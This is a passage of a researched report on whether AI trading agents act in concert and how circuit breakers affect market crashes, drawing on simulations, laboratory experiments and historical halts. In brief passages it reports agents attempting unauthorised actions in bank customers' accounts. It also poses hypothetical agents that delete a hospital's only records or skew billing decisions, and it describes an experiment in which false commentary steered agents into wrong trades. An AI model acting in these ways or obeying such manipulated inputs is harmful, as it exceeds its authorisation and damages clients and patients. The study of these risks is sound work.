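This experiment also narrows the earlier finding that shared views caused little market-wide selling. That finding held when agents disagreed with the market about particular companies. When they all took a negative view of shares in general, they pushed the whole market down even without the same overlay. How much model diversity matters in practice therefore depends on how often AI models take a negative view of the whole market at the same time.

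### How well the finding holds up

One independent researcher built the simulation and published the code and data so that others can check them. Its agents follow equations and do not run on language models. The 20 shares are all large and easy to trade, and the market has no bonds or loans, where forced sales can move prices much further. It also has no professional traders who might buy cheaply from the agents or sell ahead of them.

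Kohli also had to assume how much of the market agents hold and how many use each overlay, because there is almost no data on their trading. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that records coordination between firms in a live market. The percentages in Kohli's table are therefore best read as a ranking of remedies, and even that ranking needs to be tested with real language models.

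Wang and Saxena (2026) come closest to providing one in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They recorded how three language models traded in different situations, then simulated hundreds of agents that copied this behavior while trading a single stock. In every run with 400 agents, a fake headline about an investigation of the company caused a crash (a fall of at least 5 percent), even when the agents copied a mix of the three models. This is consistent with Kohli's view that using a few different models offers little protection against news that reaches all of them.

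Varying the agents' timing helped more, but in effect it only raised the number of agents the market could handle before crashing. When each agent had its own decision cycle, between one and ten minutes long, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 percent of runs and 600 agents did so in 97 percent. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400.

In one respect, their results count against Kohli. When a crash began for other reasons, 400 agents on the model most inclined to sell deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. With the three models mixed, the fall was 12.8 percent, because one of them did not sell merely in response to falling prices. Kohli's agents have the same overlays whichever model they use, so changing the model cannot change when they cut risk. If the language model itself decides when to sell, changing the model may amount to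 changing the rule.

Some evidence from real use suggests that settings matter more than models. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two fleets of cryptocurrency-trading agents on platforms that they run themselves. In the fleet that used mostly simulated money, the users' risk setting strongly affected how much the agents borrowed to trade. Separately, three leading models made decisions of indistinguishable quality when they replayed 416 recorded situations.

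However, the same agents borrowed about as much in volatile markets as in calm ones. They had no equivalent of the volatility targets that drive much of the selling in Kohli's simulation. Barton and colleagues recommend that the trading software automatically reduce borrowing when volatility rises. They also found that closing each position after a fixed 2 percent loss or 4 percent gain would have improved the average result.

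Both changes make sense for a single agent, but if every platform adopted them with the same numbers, they would create the synchronised selling that Kohli warns about. Wang and Saxena tested a similar rule, under which agents sold everything after a 3 percent loss. The rule turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than half, because each round of sales pushed more agents past the threshold. A rule that made agents stop trading at the same loss and keep their holdings prevented them from deepening a crash that had started elsewhere. The action a rule requires can therefore matter as much as whether agents have different thresholds.

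Other researchers put more weight on the models. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) argues that AI systems which interpret markets in similar ways develop the same blind spots, which stay hidden until a crisis. Differences in risk preferences provide only a limited buffer, so varied settings could fail if the models became similar enough. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), a market of six agents, each using a different model, behaved very differently from one run to the next and sometimes produced a bubble. Errors common to all six still accounted for 41 percent of the average agent's squared forecasting error. Mixing models can therefore change how a whole market behaves, contrary to what Kohli's result might suggest, but the change is not always for the better.

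### Where Kohli and Nagaraj and Lee disagree

Nagaraj and Lee want regulators to limit shared dependence on any single foundation model before problems arise. Kohli disputes that this would remedy market-wide selling, because the tail loss was unchanged with ten equal providers. On Kohli's figures, breaking up a concentrated AI market without addressing the overlays would not make sell-offs any milder.

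Nagaraj and Lee's findings on the failure of a single provider are compatible with Kohli's. Their argument for model diversity concerns faults in a shared model, and diversity did limit the damage from such a fault in Kohli's experiment with false news. They also agree with Kohli that diversity is sometimes not enough. Kohli's agents react to prices, while those in Nagaraj and Lee's proof rely on their peers, but in both cases the agents share a response to stress that changing the model does not remove.

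Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim, that only prevention works, is about irreversible harm. They accept that other controls work well on harm that people can undo. Most of the damage in Kohli's market can be undone, because prices recover as the market absorbs the sales, although a client who sold near the bottom may never recover the loss. Staggering the sales helps because the damage depends on how many agents sell at once. Staggering would do little about an agent that deletes a hospital's only copy of its records, since the loss is the same whatever other agents do.

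## Do AI agents in fact act alike?

Each of these tools is worth using only if AI agents move together often enough to do damage. Researchers have good evidence that language models make the same mistakes. They know much less about whether agents act together, and nearly all of what they know comes from laboratory games and simulated markets. In those experiments, whether agents act together depends on their information, their instructions and how they learn.

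### Shared mistakes

In the largest comparison, which is not about finance, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of more than 350 language models, as Jillian Ross and colleagues recount in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, choosing among them at random would produce a match a third of the time. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since people also fall for tempting wrong answers. But Goel and colleagues (2025), whom Ross and colleagues also cite, found that models agree more on their mistakes as they become more capable.

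Forecasts show a similar pattern. Wang and Saxena cite a prediction-market study in which ten forecasters built on language models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula for the effective number, that implies an average correlation of nearly 0.7. Kohli cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models expect recent returns to continue about three times as strongly as human forecasters do. If so, a falling market could make many agents pessimistic about shares in general, the condition under which shared views did cause market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation.

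Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 scenarios to see whether their trading decisions were correlated. Kohli's simulation draws on this test. The models were mostly small or mid-sized and came from four companies. The scenarios varied in how far the price was from the asset's true value, how it had moved recently, how volatile it was and what analysts thought. Each model made five decisions per scenario, which the researchers averaged. Before measuring the correlation, they subtracted the part of each model's trading that followed the gap between the price and the true value.

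More capable models were more correlated with each other, but sharing a provider made no detectable difference. The variance of the remaining part was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging across models cannot remove about half of this variance, 0.010, which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so a firm that adds a second leading model from another company may gain less independence than it expects.

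This result should be treated with caution. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The researchers also subtracted only the reaction to the price gap. Two models that read the analysts' opinions in the same sensible way would therefore look correlated, so some of the similarity in trading that the floor measures may reflect good judgment. Weaker models could also look less correlated only because they answer more erratically.

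### The case for calmer markets

People also panic together and chase rising prices, so similarity among agents does not show that they would make markets worse. The best evidence for optimism comes from Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment by Cipriani and Guarino (2009), using language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals in London.

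Hansen and Lee ran a trading experiment separately with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. In the experiment, eight traders take turns to buy an asset, sell it or do nothing. The asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Before trading, each trader sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. A trader herds when it ignores its signal to copy what most others have done.

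In one version, the price adjusts fully after each trade, and herding is never profitable. In another, the price adjusts slowly because whoever sets it thinks there is only a 15 percent chance that the asset's value has changed. After two purchases in a row, the price has reached only about 58. An informed trader knows that the earlier buyers were probably informed too, so even after a bad signal, the trader should value the asset at about 69 and expect to profit by copying them.

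| Version of the experiment | Professionals' decisions that followed the private signal | AI agents' decisions that followed it | AI agents' decisions to herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price adjusts fully | 46% | 61% | 0% |
| Price adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% | 0% |
| Price adjusts slowly, and the prompt tells agents when herding pays | – | – | 47% |

The agents' independence was partly a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their written explanations, they estimated the asset's value from their own signal alone, which gives 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because the price was below 30, ignoring the four sales in a row that had just pushed it down. In the slow-price version, the agents never herded, although herding would have been better in more than a third of decisions.

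The agents' behavior depended heavily on their instructions. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding was optimal, they herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Trading firms have an obvious reason to tune their agents for profit, so the agents they use may herd more than untuned models do. All four models are now old, and Hansen and Lee did not set out to test what happens when many firms use the same model.

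That last limit matters because the private signals gave the agents a reason to act differently. Agents that read the same news in effect receive the same signal, so following it faithfully makes them more alike. If two agents each follow a shared signal 97 percent of the time, independently of each other, both will follow it 94 percent of the time. For two professionals who each follow it 51 percent of the time, the figure is only 26 percent. Less herding in Hansen and Lee's sense could therefore mean more correlated trading.

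Correlated trading can still be useful if the shared information is right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed traders that bought and sold at random with agents running on one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). As agents replaced the random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When agents made up the whole market, the average error was only about 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. The agents all bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high.

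### When the information is wrong

The benefit disappeared when Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary. In each round, eight comments said the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. Every order had moved the price toward the true value under ordinary, mixed commentary, but under the false commentary only 68 percent of the Gemini agents' orders did so, 54 percent of the Haiku agents' and 42 percent of the Sonnet agents'. In markets with only AI agents, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

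This shows that the same agents can steady a market or disrupt it, depending on what they read. Each simulated market contained agents of only one model, so the experiment could not test whether using different models would have helped. The test was also severe, because real commentators rarely agree so completely and an agent with access to other sources might have checked the claim.

Hansen and Lee produced a shared mistake without giving the agents any false information. They changed the colours of the private signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and explained this in the instructions. On average, the agents then traded in the wrong direction in a quarter of decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time, presumably because it had learned the usual meaning of the colours in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, behaved much as it had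 before the change.

Newer models may therefore lose some of these habits. But in Ross and colleagues' false-commentary test, the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the wrong direction most often, so better reasoning does not reliably protect agents from a misleading source they all trust.

### A run on a simulated fund

A run differs from a trading mistake because withdrawing money can be the right choice if enough others withdraw. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank (ECB) research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. A fund with very weak finances fails whatever investors do, and one with strong finances survives even if everyone withdraws. Between these extremes, the fund's survival depends on how many investors stay.

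The experiment included two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions, keeps a score for each, and adjusts that score after every payoff. The other was a language model that read a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

The Q-learning investors all took their money out, even when the fund was strong enough to survive a complete run. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. In an invented example, leaving always pays $1, while staying pays $2 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of $1.80. If a program moves its estimate halfway toward each new result, one failure will cut its estimate for staying from $1.80 to 90 cents, less than the $1 from leaving. The program then usually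 leaves, so it rarely gets the good results that would correct the estimate.

These programs all end up worse off, unlike the pricing algorithms that other economists have found colluding, which end up with higher profits. Learning in the same way from the same kind of loss was enough to make the programs act alike, without a shared language model or any messages between them.

The language-model investors never left a strong fund. When the outcome depended on what others did, some left and some stayed, even though they were identical and had the same instructions. Anand and colleagues used a language model to classify the investors' written reasoning and found that they had different expectations about the others. Economic theory allows either outcome in such cases, and the prompt favoured neither.

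These results suggest that copies of one model will not always do the same thing. Disagreement does not make the fund safe, though. If it fails once 40 percent of investors leave, it will still fail when half of them leave and half stay. Anand and colleagues describe the behaviour as unpredictable, which is also a problem for a supervisor who has to decide when to step in. The bulletin doesn't name the language models or give the number of investors, so it is hard to tell how far the result would extend to newer models.

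Anand and colleagues then gave each language-model investor its own imprecise estimate of the fund's health. Although the estimates differed, these investors' expectations became more similar and they took the same action. The Q-learning investors did not respond to the estimates.

This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which agents had to choose at random and private identifiers made their choices nearly independent. The results probably differ because an identifier contains no information about the choice, whereas each private estimate was a rough measurement of the same fund. Giving agents different data may do little to make their choices more independent if all the data describe the same thing.

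### The same answer at the same time

Most of these experiments measure whether agents give the same answer, but financial tools such as trading halts are designed for firms that act at the same time. Agents that give the same answer may still act at different times. Suppose 1,000 agents would all sell after reading a certain report. If each reviews its portfolio once every 20 trading days, and the reviews are evenly spread, about 50 agents sell each day. If a news alert prompts them all to review immediately, all 1,000 sell within the same minute.

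Agents can also act together without agreeing, for example when they follow the same selling rule. Kohli's comparison with an older automated adviser that staggered its reviews suggests that timing has a large effect of its own.

The laboratory evidence on timing is weak. Kim and colleagues compared answers to questions, for which timing is irrelevant. Hansen and Lee had the agents trade one at a time, so the agents could not have rushed to sell together. Anand and colleagues report what share of investors left the fund, but not how quickly. Wang and Saxena simulated the timing of trades, but chose the decision cycles themselves instead of observing them in real use.

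Timing will also depend on how much freedom people give their agents. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors in which 62 percent said they used AI tools for investment decisions. If more of them let agents trade without asking first, the same advice could produce a much faster reaction.

Outside markets, agents that repeat a mistake slowly may do as much harm as agents that make it together. Ross and colleagues describe how this could happen in medical billing, but have no data on it. Agents that prepare hospital bills might all interpret an ambiguous rule in the hospitals' favour, while agents that check claims for insurers learn to reject more of them. Overcharging and wrongful refusals could then build up over months, and a safeguard that responds only to sudden surges in activity would not be triggered.

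### A warning about bank runs

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned about both similarity and speed in a speech on 16 November 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026), Barr said that traders using a small group of models with overlapping training data could react to news in similar ways, so a flaw shared by the models, or manipulated inputs, could disrupt markets more widely.

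Barr also described how agents might speed up a bank run. An agent that detects a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs of trouble at a bank, could move its user's deposits automatically. Banks and regulators would have less time to respond than when customers decide on transfers themselves.

This is a forecast about agents that few people yet use in this way, and Barr said that generative AI was not yet in wide use for autonomous trading. The speech's one observation from current practice was that large banks had found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts without authorization that the banks could verify. This shows that agents are already reaching bank accounts, but not that they move money together.

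The speech followed a Federal Reserve report in which 87 percent of the contacts surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. That figure offers little support for the forecast, because none of the concerns listed in Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) requires agents to act alike. The contacts were concerned about cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI projects, and a slowdown in AI profits that might bring down share prices.

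Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that agents will move everyone's deposits any time soon. Inertia does protect banks, since many people leave money in accounts that pay less than they could get elsewhere. An agent that constantly compares rates would remove that protection, but only for customers who set it up and let it move their money.

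The ECB experiment is the closest thing to a test of Barr's scenario, and Anand and colleagues say their framework can also describe bank runs. The language-model investors did not abandon a healthy fund, so a run by such agents on a sound bank looks less likely. But these investors had to judge whether others would leave. An agent told to move deposits whenever another bank pays half a percentage point more doesn't need to make that judgment. If thousands of customers gave their agents that instruction, their money could leave together even if no agent expected a run.

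### Records that would settle the question

Agents already trade with real money, so market operators could supply some of the missing evidence. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes an experimental market in which 3,505 people funded and configured agents or helped test them. The operator of such a market can count how many agents sell in each minute, hour or day.

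An operator could learn a lot about whether its agents act alike by counting how many sell each day. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents sells on 5 percent of days. If they decide independently, about 50 will sell on a typical day, and the count will usually be within 15 of that. If the average correlation between their decisions is 0.1, the standard deviation of the daily count rises from about 7 to about 69. Many days would then have almost no sellers, and a few would have hundreds. The operator could see this without examining any customer's account, and a regulator could add up the counts from several operators.

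The counts alone would not show why the agents acted together, since news can give many investors a good reason to sell on the same day. Researchers would need to compare the agents with human investors and older trading programs that faced the same news. They would also need to know which model, data sources and automatic rules each agent used, and whether a person had to approve its trades.

Model updates could help separate the causes. When a provider releases a new version, some operators switch at once and others wait. If only the agents that switched begin to act differently, the model is probably the cause. An interruption to a widely used data source would allow a similar comparison. Researchers could also replay old situations with different models, as Barton and colleagues did with their trading agents, but a replay can only show whether the models would have made the same decision.

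The most useful records would cover a week of severe market stress, because agents that look independent in quiet months may all react to the same warning sign. The records might show that agents sold within the same minutes far more often than people did. If this happened mainly among agents with the same selling rule, whatever their model, it would support Kohli's remedy. If it happened among agents on one model, whatever their rules, it would support Nagaraj and Lee's call to limit dependence on any single model. If agents with different models and different rules still sold together, neither change would be enough, and regulators would have more reason to want a way to slow or halt trading across the whole market.

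## Do trading halts calm a rush or hasten it?

Exchanges have halted trading in falling markets for almost forty years, but the evidence comes from people and simpler programs rather than AI agents. Some halts have calmed a rush to sell, and others have probably hastened one. A pause gives buyers time to notice that shares have become cheap, but holders who expect a pause have a reason to sell before it begins. The effect seems to depend largely on how the halt is designed.

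### The 1987 crash and the case for halts

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. Many big investors were relying on portfolio insurance, which uses a formula to set how much a fund holds in shares. In one version, a fund with $100 million sets a floor of $90 million and keeps five times the difference, or $50 million, in shares. If shares fall 4 percent, the fund loses $2 million, so the difference shrinks to $8 million and the formula allows only $40 million in shares. The fund still holds $48 million, so it sells $8 million of shares into a falling market.

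The *Brady Report* (1988), by a presidential task force, describes how a backlog of these sales built up. By the weekend before the crash, prices had fallen far enough to require at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had made only about $4 billion of them. Other traders could guess that more selling was coming, and some sold ahead of it.

The task force recommended halts for future crashes. A pause would let firms settle their debts and check that their trading partners were solvent. It would also let exchanges announce how far sell orders outnumbered buy orders, which might attract bargain hunters. The task force also hoped halts would dispel an "illusion of liquidity". Each portfolio insurer had assumed it could sell at close to the last price, but they could not all do so at once.

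Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, who had worked on the task force's staff, later formalized part of this argument in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991). Their models concern what a buyer doesn't know when placing an order. Suppose a pension fund thinks a share is worth $100 and sees a last price of $85. If it orders at whatever price is available, it may pay $80 or $95, depending on orders it cannot see. It can set a maximum price, but it still cannot make the order depend on everything else happening in the market. This uncertainty is small on an ordinary day but large when selling is very heavy, and it can keep buyers away when they are most needed. Greenwald and Stein concluded that well-designed halts may help by giving traders some of the missing information.

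The 1987 crash offers some support for this. The Tel Aviv exchange had halts and published the imbalance between buy and sell orders an hour before its opening auction. According to *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993), the halts reduced the initial loss and the next morning's imbalance, but did not change how far prices eventually fell.

Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) add a second argument for halts. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, they compare a falling stock market to a bank run, since investors may sell only because they expect others to. A halt could interrupt such selling, though they warn that it is often unclear how regulators should set one. Fast selling may also do damage on its own. Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated how far prices would be expected to fall in several crashes, given how much investors sold. Prices fell somewhat more than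 predicted in 1987 and in the 2010 flash crash, perhaps because the selling was too fast. They fell somewhat less than predicted in 1929, perhaps partly because the selling was slower.

### The magnet effect

The main objection to halts is that traders can anticipate them. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can make prices more volatile and the fall steeper. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it.

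Suppose a holder expects to lose a further 3 percent if a halt traps them, because the price will be that much lower when trading resumes. Selling now costs 0.5 percent, since a hurried seller gets a poor price. To keep the example simple, waiting costs nothing if no halt comes. If the chance of a halt is p, waiting then costs 3p percent on average, and selling is the better choice once that exceeds 0.5 percent:

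critical chance = cost of selling now / extra loss if trapped = 0.5 / 3 = 1/6

The holder therefore sells once the chance of a halt passes one in six, even if they have no other reason to sell.

Suppose that 1,000 AI agents face these costs and estimate the chance of a halt from the same model and the same data. None sells while the estimate is 15 percent, but all of them sell when it reaches 17 percent. If their selling costs instead ranged evenly from 0.2 to 1.2 percent, 250 agents would already have sold at 15 percent, and the rise to 17 percent would add only about 60 more. The identical agents' sales would push the price towards the threshold and could make a fairly unlikely halt almost certain. An agent that foresaw this would sell even sooner.

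The formula also suggests ways to weaken the magnet effect. If being trapped in a halt meant losing only 1 percent, holders would wait to sell until the chance of a halt reached 50 percent. If prices usually recovered during halts, holders would have no reason to rush.

The model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) produces the magnet effect through a different mechanism. Optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. A large price move while the market is closed can ruin an investor who has borrowed heavily, so the optimists have to reduce their borrowing before a halt. They do this by selling shares to the pessimists, who buy only at a price that looks low enough to them. As the price nears the threshold, volatility rises sharply and trading surges. In a 2017 draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang found that the effect was stronger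 when the pessimists had little of the market's wealth, because the price had mostly reflected the optimists' views and had further to fall.

The 2024 paper includes data that support these predictions, but other researchers have looked for the magnet effect and not found it. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two large European exchanges and did not find that an approaching interruption made trading more aggressive or volatile. The two results may be compatible. A pause of a few minutes in one share traps a holder much less than a market-wide halt does, so according to the formula the holder has less reason to hurry.

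### What happened when markets halted

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large American investor used a program to sell about $4 billion of stock-index futures, contracts that track the value of a share index. The program sold at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. The futures fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems paused trading in them for five seconds because the waiting orders could have set off a further cascade. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

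That five-second pause is the best evidence for halts, and it suggests that programs may need only a very short break. But it covered only the futures. Individual shares kept collapsing for several minutes, and some traded for a penny. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the market's fall stayed just under the 10 percent threshold then in force. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), an analysis by IEX, an American stock exchange, reports that the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better. Regulators lowered the threshold to 7 percent and introduced pauses for single stocks.

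The new single-stock pauses came under the most strain on 24 August 2015. After heavy losses in China, American shares opened sharply lower, and exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. With some of the shares halted or not yet open, dealers could not tell what a basket was worth or protect themselves against losses, and many withdrew. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held, and exchanges reopened them and then halted them again. Each pause was reasonable for the security concerned, but together the pauses disrupted the trading that keeps fund prices in line with share prices.

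The clearest failure was in China. From 1 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in the country's main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the first threshold in the early afternoon and the second about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that night. The narrow gap between the thresholds gave holders a strong reason to sell quickly after the first halt, because a further fall of 2 percentage points would trap them until the next day.

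| Market | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5%: 15 minutes | 7%: rest of the day | none |
| United States, March 2020 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |
| South Korea, 2026 | 8%: 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction | 15%: the same | 20%: rest of the day |

The United States had used its market-wide halt only once, in 1997, before the pandemic led to four halts in ten days. Westlaw Journal (2020) reports that after each of the first three, prices recovered a little, then fell again and closed below their level at the halt.

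| Date in 2020 | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The market's fall did not reach the second threshold on any of these days, so the American breaker avoided China's quick succession of halts, but it did not stop the decline. Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, asked in an article for MIT Sloan whether it was necessary to stop the market so often during "a major fundamental shock". If shares are falling because companies really are worth less, a pause can make the fall more orderly but cannot remove the reason for it.

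### South Korea in 2026

Most of the recent halts have been in South Korea. Its exchange stops all trading when its main index, the KOSPI, has been down 8 percent for a minute. Seven of the 13 such halts recorded by mid-July 2026 happened that year, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). The market had often rebounded the day after earlier halts, but it fell further after several of the newer ones. By 6 November, the year's total had reached at least ten.

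The KOSPI fell further after one halt and partly recovered after another. On 23 June the exchange halted trading at 2:33 p.m. with the index down 8.07 percent, and the index closed down 9.99 percent, Kim Na-ri (2026) reported for the Korean site Insight. Three days later the exchange halted trading with the index down 8 percent, and the index closed down about 5 percent, according to Kim Bo-ra (2026) in the newspaper Segye Ilbo.

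On 6 November the KOSPI reached the threshold three minutes after the opening. American technology shares had fallen sharply overnight, and the S&P 500 had lost 4.4 percent, too little to halt trading in New York. A halt that early applies to orders that built up before the market opened. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs, activating circuit breaker* (2026) records another restriction at 9:34 a.m., about a minute after the 20-minute halt and the 10-minute auction would have ended.

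This second restriction was a "sidecar", a rule that stops only program trading, in which computers buy or sell whole baskets of shares. Of the tools now in use, it comes closest to pausing AI agents while people keep trading. If KOSPI futures move 5 percent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program orders in that direction for five minutes. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 sidecars on the KOSPI by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008.

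The sidecars often failed to stop a fall. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that on 28 and 29 July shares kept falling after a sidecar until a full halt followed. Critics told Lee that orders pile up during the five-minute pause and then flood in, and that traders may rush to place orders as the threshold approaches. The economist Shin Se-don replied that an overheated market was bound to correct, whatever the rule. The United States scrapped its sidecar in 1999.

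Shared selling rules may also have contributed to Korea's volatility. A fund that promises twice the daily return of a share has to sell after the share falls. With $100 million of investors' money, it holds a $200 million exposure. A 5 percent fall leaves $90 million of investors' money and a $190 million exposure, so the fund sells $10 million to return to twice its assets. Many people partly blamed such funds for the market's swings, according to AMRO, a research body that monitors East Asian economies. In July 2026 Korean regulators suspended new listings of the funds that track single stocks. This is closer to Kohli's approach of changing the selling rules than to a halt.

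### Comparing halted with unhalted trading

These episodes cannot show what would have happened without a halt. If prices moved at random after a halt, about half of halted days would end below the trigger level and half above it. Korea could therefore easily have had two different outcomes in one week even if halts had no effect.

Researchers try to measure a halt's effect by comparing the halted share with a similar share that kept trading. They look at volatility, liquidity and price discovery separately, because a halt can improve one and harm another. Volatility is how much prices swing. Liquidity is how cheaply someone can trade a large amount, and one sign of it is the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. Price discovery is how well and how quickly prices reflect what traders know.

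Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied the single-stock pauses that American exchanges introduced after the flash crash. They used Nasdaq's records of individual orders and difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Prices became more informative during a pause, but afterwards they were less stable and liquidity was worse. Traders also acted differently when they expected a pause. Hautsch and Horvath concluded that pauses do not "cool off" markets but cause extra volatility. This counts against the expectation that a pause will calm agents down, though the more informative prices support Greenwald and Stein's argument about information.

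*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports mixed but more favourable results for the four halts of March 2020. Volatility and spreads rose immediately after reopening, but trading volume also rose, and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen hardest. The paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilize the market. Bringing back buyers may involve a brief rise in volatility, so a researcher who measured only the first few minutes after trading resumes could judge the halts too harshly.

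Official and industry reviews of the same month were positive too. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), in which the American exchanges examined their own rule, found that the halts had calmed volatility without causing harm and recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute length. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that returns stabilized and selling pressure eased after the halts. These conclusions deserve less weight than those of independent researchers because exchanges run the halts they were judging.

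In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the country's breaker failed to stabilize the market, delayed price discovery and added to volatility.

| Study | Volatility | Liquidity | Price discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hautsch and Horvath, single US stocks | Higher after the pause | Worse after the pause | Better during the pause |
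| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, March 2020 | Higher just after reopening | Wider spreads, but more trading | – |
| Wang, Kim and colleagues, China | Higher | – | Delayed |
| *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers*, Tel Aviv | Smaller initial loss | Smaller imbalance the next morning | No long-run change |

Even the careful comparisons have weaknesses. Something has just happened to a halted share, and that event, rather than the halt, may explain what follows. A halt in one share can also disturb an unhalted one if dealers trade both, as happened with the funds in August 2015. Market-wide halts are harder to study because they leave no unhalted shares in the same market. Researchers have to use other days or other countries for comparison, and March 2020 was full of news about the pandemic and emergency measures from governments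 and central banks.

Traders who fear a halt can also affect prices on days when none happens. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a review for the British government (not the American investor guide of the same name), makes this point and adds that halts are too rare for reliable tests. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy says this rarity is why so much of the research is theoretical. In most of that theory, halts are worse than uninterrupted trading because they delay price adjustments.

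Korea's halts in 2026 may eventually provide better evidence, particularly if researchers can compare days when the index's fall just reached 8 percent with days when it just missed. But the ten or so halts happened in one turbulent year, so they are not independent experiments.

### Which features matter

Halts appear to work best when traders lose little by being caught in one. Shorter halts reduce that loss, and on two European exchanges with different rules, shorter pauses and narrower price limits were more effective. A short halt is not enough by itself, though, since Hautsch and Horvath found extra volatility after pauses of only minutes. A halt also has to last long enough for its purpose. A program can recalculate in five seconds, but a person may need much longer to check whether the program has misread the news, or to find money to buy with.

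The distance between thresholds seems to matter more than the level of the first one. Few people would call China's first threshold, a 5 percent fall, small for a whole market, but its breaker might have done less harm if the second threshold had been 12 percent instead of 7. The type of trigger may also matter. The model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* has a weaker magnet effect when a halt depends on volatility rather than on a fixed price, because traders then have no set price to race towards.

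Keeping the threshold secret, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest for AI agents, has less support. In the European comparison, disclosing thresholds made no difference, perhaps because traders could work them out from past trades. Capable agents could presumably do the same.

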